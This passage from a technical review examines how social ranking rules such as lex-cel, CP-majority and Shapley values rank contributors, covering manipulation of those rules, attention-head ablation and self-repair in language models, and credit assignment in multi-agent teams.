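To see how often such opportunities arise, Allouche and colleagues generated 1,000 random coalitional rankings for each size. The table gives the share in which at least one component could manipulate the result:

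| Rule | 3 components | 4 components | 5 components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copeland-like | 8% | 17% | 38% |
| Ordinal Banzhaf | 38% | 78% | 89% |
| Kramer–Simpson-like | 66% | 100% | 100% |

Elsewhere, the paper gives slightly higher figures for five components, 41% for the Copeland-like method and 92% for the ordinal Banzhaf index. It also proves that determining whether a component can manipulate any of the three rules is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm does it quickly in every large case. This hardness offers little protection in small groups, where the paper's program found the manipulations.

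These shares probably overstate the danger for ensembles and data. The simulated manipulator knows the whole ranking and can lower each coalition separately by any amount. A model's owner submits one set of predictions, which affects all of the model's coalitions together, and a dataset's owner usually doesn't know what the others will contribute. Real coalitional rankings are also far from random.

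The Shapley value also resists sabotage, so such resistance isn't a reason to prefer lex-cel. The difference between two components' Shapley values depends only on coalitions that contain exactly one of them, so a component can't gain on a rival by weakening the coalitions it belongs to. Its own value falls too, because each of its marginal contributions stays the same or shrinks. When model A becomes overconfident, its Shapley value drops from 0.123 to 0.102, and it loses first place to B. The same argument applies to Banzhaf and leave-one-out.

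### Punishing sabotage, and other ways to cheat

*Sabotage-proof social ranking solutions* (2025) defines two conditions for ranking rules. A rule is *sabotage-proof* if no component can improve its position relative to any other by weakening coalitions it belongs to. It is *strongly sabotage-proof* if it also penalises certain kinds of sabotage. Lex-cel meets only the first condition, as does CP-majority when there are at least four components. Dual lex-cel meets both. Among the rules the paper calls linear, it is the only one that is strongly sabotage-proof and satisfies coalitional anonymity.

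Suppose the pair AB scores 0.60 instead of 0.82. Lex-cel still ranks the models C, A, B because the two best pairs are the same as before. CP-majority's ranking doesn't change either. Dual lex-cel ranked them A, B, C before the change, but AB is now the worst sub-ensemble apart from the empty one, so C moves to first and A drops to second.

The penalty also moves B from second place to last, although A caused the damage. A coalitional ranking shows that AB performs badly, but it can't show which component is responsible. Another drawback of dual lex-cel is that, with monotone scores, it usually just orders the components by how well they do alone.

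None of these results covers a contributor who submits the same data twice or copies someone else's. Because lex-cel ranks duplicates lower, a dataset's owner could overtake a rival by submitting a copy of the rival's data under a new name, without weakening any existing coalition. Anyone who ranks outside contributions with lex-cel should therefore find and merge duplicates first.

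## Ranking components inside a neural network and agents in a team

Duplicate components are harder to find inside a neural network, because one may take on another's function only after researchers remove the other. These components are attention heads, neurons or whole layers, and a coalition is the set that researchers leave intact when they ablate the rest. In a team of language-model agents, a coalition is the set of agents that take part in a run. Researchers have ranked both kinds of component with single ablations, Shapley values, regressions and pairwise judgements. None of the studies below tests a social ranking rule, but their results are enough to work out what some of the rules would do.

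### Three ways to ablate a head

Later layers use a head's output, so an ablated head still has to output something. *Zero ablation* sets the output to zero. *Mean ablation* sets it to the head's average output over many inputs, and *resampled ablation* uses the head's output for a different input, picked at random. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero is an arbitrary choice, since there is no reason to expect it to be neutral.

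The choice can reorder the coalitions. Suppose three heads each add a number to a total, and the model answers "yes" if the total is above 10. Half of the correct answers are "yes". Head A always adds 10. Head B adds 2 when the correct answer is "yes" and −2 when it is "no". Head C adds 1 or −1 in the same way, but has the wrong sign in 20% of cases of each kind. The accuracies, in per cent, are:

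| Heads left intact | ABC | AB | BC | AC | B | C | A | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 100 | 100 | 50 | 80 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Mean ablation | 100 | 100 | 100 | 80 | 100 | 80 | 50 | 50 |
| Resampled ablation | 100 | 100 | 100 | 50 | 100 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

Setting A to zero makes the total too low to ever produce a "yes", whereas mean ablation of A changes nothing because A's average is also 10. Resampling B adds a random 2 or −2, which outweighs the evidence from C.

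Lex-cel ranks the heads in the order A, B, C with zero ablation and B, C, A with mean ablation. With resampled ablation, it ranks B first and ties A and C. CP-majority and the Shapley value give the same three rankings, as does any other method that satisfies symmetry and strict desirability. No ordinal rule can correct for the choice of ablation, because each kind produces a different coalitional ranking.

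In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) distinguish *deletion*, the loss of the information a component supplies, from *spoofing*, the damage done by putting misleading information in its place. The damage from zeroing head A is all spoofing, since A carries no information about the answer. To reduce spoofing, they propose *optimal ablation*, which replaces a component's output with the constant that damages the model least.

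One comparison of these methods used GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 144 attention heads. The model had to complete sentences about two people, such as Mary and John, in which Mary gives something to someone and the correct next word is "John". The reference ranking came from an ablation that replaces each component's output with its output on a matching sentence with different names. The rank correlation with this reference was 0.59 for zero ablation, about 0.83 for both mean and resampled ablation, and 0.91 for optimal ablation. However, the constant that optimal ablation finds for one missing head may not work when fifty are missing, so ranking all coalitions this way could require a new search for each.

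The choice of ablation method matters most for small coalitions, because more of the network runs on substitute values. In *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), keeping only the components identified as important preserved 33% of a model's predictions under zero ablation and 3% under resampling. When only those components were removed, the results differed by seven percentage points between the two methods. Leave-one-out uses only nearly complete coalitions, so the choice affects it less than it affects CP-majority and the Banzhaf value, which also depend on much smaller coalitions.

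Zeroing heads and mean ablation sometimes have similar effects. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) found similar losses on school maths problems when it zeroed or averaged the five most important heads in Llama-3.1-8B. But mean ablation can hide differences between sets of heads. In a pilot test for *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), mean-ablating either of two quite different sets of five heads lowered a model's maths score from about 60 to about 50.

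### From single ablations to regressions

Ablating attention heads one at a time is a form of leave-one-out. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) reports that Michel and colleagues did this in 2019 for the 144 heads of BERT, an early language model, and found that most contributed little. *Neuron Shapley* (Amirata Ghorbani and James Zou, 2020) estimates Shapley values for neurons, using mean ablation for neurons absent from a coalition. Even 144 components form about 2 × 10⁴³ coalitions, so any method for estimating Shapley values has to sample or simplify.

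*A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* (2026) ignores interactions among more than two heads for simplicity. Its score function measures how unpredictable the heads' attention patterns are rather than how well the model performs, so a head could rank high without helping with the task.

Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024) use regression to score components in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*. Their method, COAR, ablates a random set of components, records the model's output for one example and repeats this many times. It then fits a score for every component so that the intact components' scores, plus a constant, roughly add up to each observed output. For an image classifier with 22,720 components, they ablated 100,000 random sets, each containing 5% of the components.

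COAR is closely related to the semivalues. With enough samples, the difference between two components' scores equals the average change in output when one replaces the other, over coalitions that contain exactly 95% of the components. The same formula gives the difference between two components' semivalues when all the weight is on one coalition size. COAR removes any given pair together in only about one in 400 samples, so it mostly ranks components by what they add while their possible substitutes are still present.

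Shah and colleagues tested how well the scores predict the effect of new ablations and found an average Pearson correlation of 0.65, compared with 0.34 for leave-one-out. Pearson correlation measures how closely points follow a straight line and can change when the output is rescaled, so this is not an ordinal test. Their editing experiments do depend on order, because they rank the components and ablate those at one end. Ablating eight components lowered accuracy on pictures of chain-link fences from 66% to 20% without reducing overall accuracy.

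Later work has kept the regression but used far fewer samples. *See What I See, Know What I Think* (2026) ranks 1,152 heads from 200 random ablations, each removing about 5% of the heads, using a regression that favours solutions in which most heads have no effect. The paper calls the result "a ranking heuristic". With so few samples, most pairs of heads are never removed together, so the regression has little chance of detecting heads that substitute for each other. Other methods learn which components to mask, or estimate effects from gradients. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) compares several of these on attention heads and other components, and the better type depends on the task.

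### When other heads make up for the loss

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found in *The Hydra Effect* that when they ablated one attention layer of a language model, another layer compensated. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found that this also happens when many individual heads in later layers are ablated one at a time, but that the compensation is incomplete.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect in GPT-2 small on the task with two names. The score is the model's raw score for the correct name minus its raw score for the incorrect one. Earlier research had identified three primary heads that move the correct name to the output, and eight backup heads.

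| Heads ablated | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.57 | – |
| 3 primary heads | 2.29 | 0.28 |
| 8 backup heads | 2.27 | 0.30 |
| All 11 | 1.27 | 1.30 |

The losses from ablating the eleven heads one at a time sum to 0.67, about half the loss from ablating them all together. When the primary heads are removed, the backup heads' direct contribution to the margin rises from 0.57 to 1.68. When Gong and colleagues prevented this rise by holding the backups at their original outputs, the margin fell by a further 0.57.

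To see how compensation affects a ranking, we can treat the primary heads as one component, P, and the backups as another, B. We also add a hypothetical component, C, that contributes 0.50 to the margin whatever else is present. The rest of the network stays intact.

| Components left intact | PBC | BC | PC | PB | B | P | C | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | 2.57 | 2.29 | 2.27 | 2.07 | 1.79 | 1.77 | 1.27 | 0.77 |

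| Method | Ranking |
|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | C, B, P (0.50, 0.30, 0.28) |
| Lex-cel | C, B, P |
| CP-majority | B beats P, C ties with both |
| Dual lex-cel | B, P, C |
| Shapley and Banzhaf | B, P, C (0.66, 0.64, 0.50) |

Leave-one-out puts C first because P and B each compensate when the other is removed. Lex-cel must agree with leave-one-out here because the scores are monotone and every removal leaves a different margin. CP-majority takes the compensation into account but ties C with both P and B. C beats P when B is present and loses when B is absent, and it beats B when P is present and loses when P is absent. If P and B are merged into one component, their joint loss of 1.30 puts them ahead of C under every method in the table.

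Lex-cel would handle perfect compensation more easily. If either P or B alone gave the full margin and C did nothing, leave-one-out would give all three a value of zero. Lex-cel would rank C last, because P and B would each belong to four top-class coalitions and C to only three. Real compensation leaves small losses, which lex-cel then uses to rank the components. Rounding the margins in the example to whole numbers creates enough ties to move P and B ahead of C.

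In the intact model, the primary heads directly contribute 2.52 to the margin and the backups contribute 0.57. None of these methods can show this difference, because removing either group lowers the margin by almost the same amount. Any ranking based on coalition scores therefore puts the two groups close together, with the backups slightly ahead.

Gong and colleagues look for backup heads directly. They ablate each remaining head twice, once with the primary heads present and once without them, and rank the heads by how much the effect grows. A randomly chosen backup outranks a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time in this ranking, but only 60% of the time when they rank heads by single ablations. This test depends only on the order of the heads, but the method needs magnitudes to produce that order, because a coalitional ranking can't show whether one drop is larger than another.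 Someone must also identify the primary heads first.

Compensation also occurs in larger models. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026), ablating ten heads of GPT-2 XL triggered repairs totaling 0.97 in the model's raw scores, and 0.51 of that came from other components contributing more.

The word "backup" may be misleading, however. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that these components already push against the main signal in the intact model, and that removing the signal only releases this opposition rather than switching them on. To test this, they varied the strength of the signal in four language models that had to judge statements true or false. For 68 of the 81 directions tested, the backups' contribution changed roughly in a straight line with the strength of the signal, rather than staying flat and then rising as it would if they switched on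 at a threshold. Gong and colleagues likewise found a gradual response when they turned down the primary heads in steps.

If Ahmad and colleagues are right, zero, mean and resampled ablation are the same intervention at different strengths, and the amount of compensation depends on the strength. Choosing an ablation and accounting for compensation are then not separate problems. The single-ablation ranking of Gong and colleagues is consistent with this, since a backup outranks another head in 60% of comparisons under zero ablation and 75% under mean ablation.

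### Ranking ten blocks

A network divided into ten blocks has only 1,024 coalitions. Gong and colleagues took 180 seconds to ablate each of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B once, using 48 prompts and a single GPU. Scoring all the block coalitions should therefore take about three minutes, or roughly three hours with 1,000 prompts and three kinds of ablation. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) enumerates the coalitions of just three components, the inputs to an attention head, to compute their exact Shapley values.

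A ranking of blocks could proceed as follows:

1. Divide the network into about ten blocks, by layer or by known role. Ablate pairs of blocks, and consider merging any two whose joint loss is much larger than the sum of their separate losses.
2. Score all coalitions on the same prompts with each kind of ablation.
3. Put every coalition that does no better than guessing into one class at the bottom.
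4. Apply several rules that depend on different coalitions, such as lex-cel, CP-majority and the Banzhaf value.
5. Keep only the pairs that every rule ranks in the same order under every kind of ablation. Then resample the prompts and drop any pair whose order is unstable.

As with duplicate features, merging blocks helps show what the model relies on, but not which blocks an engineer could remove. A network with most of its blocks missing often produces nonsense, and without the third step, CP-majority would count differences between these meaningless outputs as votes. Leave-one-out isn't on the list because it often agrees with lex-cel by construction, so their agreement would add little evidence.

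The remaining pairs can't form a cycle, since they are all part of a single lex-cel ranking, but there may be few of them. In the example with three kinds of ablation, the only remaining pair is B above C. In the compensation example, the rules agree only that the backups rank above the primary heads, and the difference is 0.02. Resampling the prompts might change that order, because the margin after ablating the primary heads varies by about 0.1 between sets of prompts.

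A block's rank also doesn't apply to each of its heads. An engineer can split the top block into heads and rank them with the same procedure, but if the other blocks stay intact, any backups they contain will again hide what the heads contribute.

### Running a team without some of its agents

Teams of agents are usually small enough that every coalition can be evaluated. Five agents form 32 coalitions, counting the empty one. The difficulty is deciding what happens when an agent is absent, since the others respond to its messages.

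*Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (Yang, Mallick and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to do this for a team with a planner, an agent that queries a database and an analyst. The original conversation stays unchanged up to the absent agent's first turn. After that, the remaining agents write new messages, and a baseline takes the absent agent's turns. An evaluator scores the final answer from 0 to 1, and the Shapley value divides the score among the agents. The paper includes no experiments.

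The baseline for an absent agent plays the same role as the replacement value for an ablated head. If the absent planner outputs nothing, the team may stop working, which makes the planner look indispensable, but the team may perform almost as well if an ordinary model takes the planner's turns. The two baselines can order the coalitions differently, so the choice affects ordinal rules as well as the Shapley value.

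In *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Jiang, Zhu and Zhu (2026) object to reruns because each rerun requires more model calls and can change all later messages, and because a set of agents doesn't specify the order in which they speak. Their method uses a single run. A language model traces each scored part of the final answer back through the conversation and identifies the smallest groups of agents whose messages were enough to produce it. If agent B supplied the evidence and agent E turned it into the answer, they share the credit equally. An agent that merely reworded the evidence in a message E didn't need gets none.

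In a medical question-answering team of three agents, this method took 85.7% fewer model calls than computing Shapley values from every coalition. The Kendall correlation between the two sets of values was 0.81, so this study does include a test of how well their orders agree.

Once the groups are known, they determine a score for every coalition, so lex-cel or CP-majority would also need no further runs. But one conversation can't show what would have happened without an agent. Suppose a silent colleague would have found the same evidence if B had been absent. The method gives B half the credit and the colleague none, though a rerun without B would show little harm. Backup heads pose the same problem, and Jiang and colleagues find cases in which an agent's traced contribution differs from the damage caused by disrupting that agent.

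### When a model compares the agents themselves

*MARS-RA* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses an AI judge's comparisons to train simulated robots that cooperate on tasks such as herding sheep from one room to another. The robots learn by reinforcement and are not language models. At each step, the judge, a model that can process images, compares the camera views of two robots to judge which contributes more to the team. It judges every pair in both orders to reduce any bias towards the first or second image. A Bradley–Terry model turns the answers into scores, which serve as extra rewards.

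This worked better than asking the same model to score each robot from 0 to 1. Direct scoring led to unstable learning and lower success overall on the three main tasks, although the two approaches did about equally well on five tasks in the cooking game *Overcooked*. The comparisons were also fairly consistent, with cycles in 9% of groups of three, compared with 25% for random answers. Judgments from Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model used as the judge, matched the tasks' own detailed reward function more than 70% of the time.

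MARS-RA's judge compares two robots from the same team, whereas all the methods above compare coalitions. Robots leave the task temporarily when their simulated batteries run out, but MARS-RA doesn't use these absences to compare the team's performance with and without a given robot. Wang and colleagues prove that the scores converge to Shapley values if the judge's underlying preferences equal the Shapley values. They present this as a way to interpret the scores under ideal conditions and don't suggest that MARS-RA recovers Shapley values in practice.

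The three-feature example shows how much this assumes. Suppose agents 2 and 3 each find the same document, which is worth 7 points, and agent 1 can turn it into an answer worth 10 but is useless without it. A judge is asked whether agent 1 or agent 2 contributed more. The judge should choose agent 2 if they think in Shapley values, and agent 1 if they consider what the team would lose without each agent. If they count swaps, they should call it a tie. More comparisons would give a more precise estimate of the judge's opinion, but they wouldn't show which of these criteria the judge had used.

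Comparing the results of coalitions avoids this ambiguity, because the judge only has to say which of two answers is better and the ranking rule determines the credit. CP-majority needs 6 such comparisons for a team of three, 24 for a team of four and 80 for a team of five, whereas comparing the agents directly takes only 3, 6 and 10. In a small team, one could do both and check whether the two methods give the same ranking.
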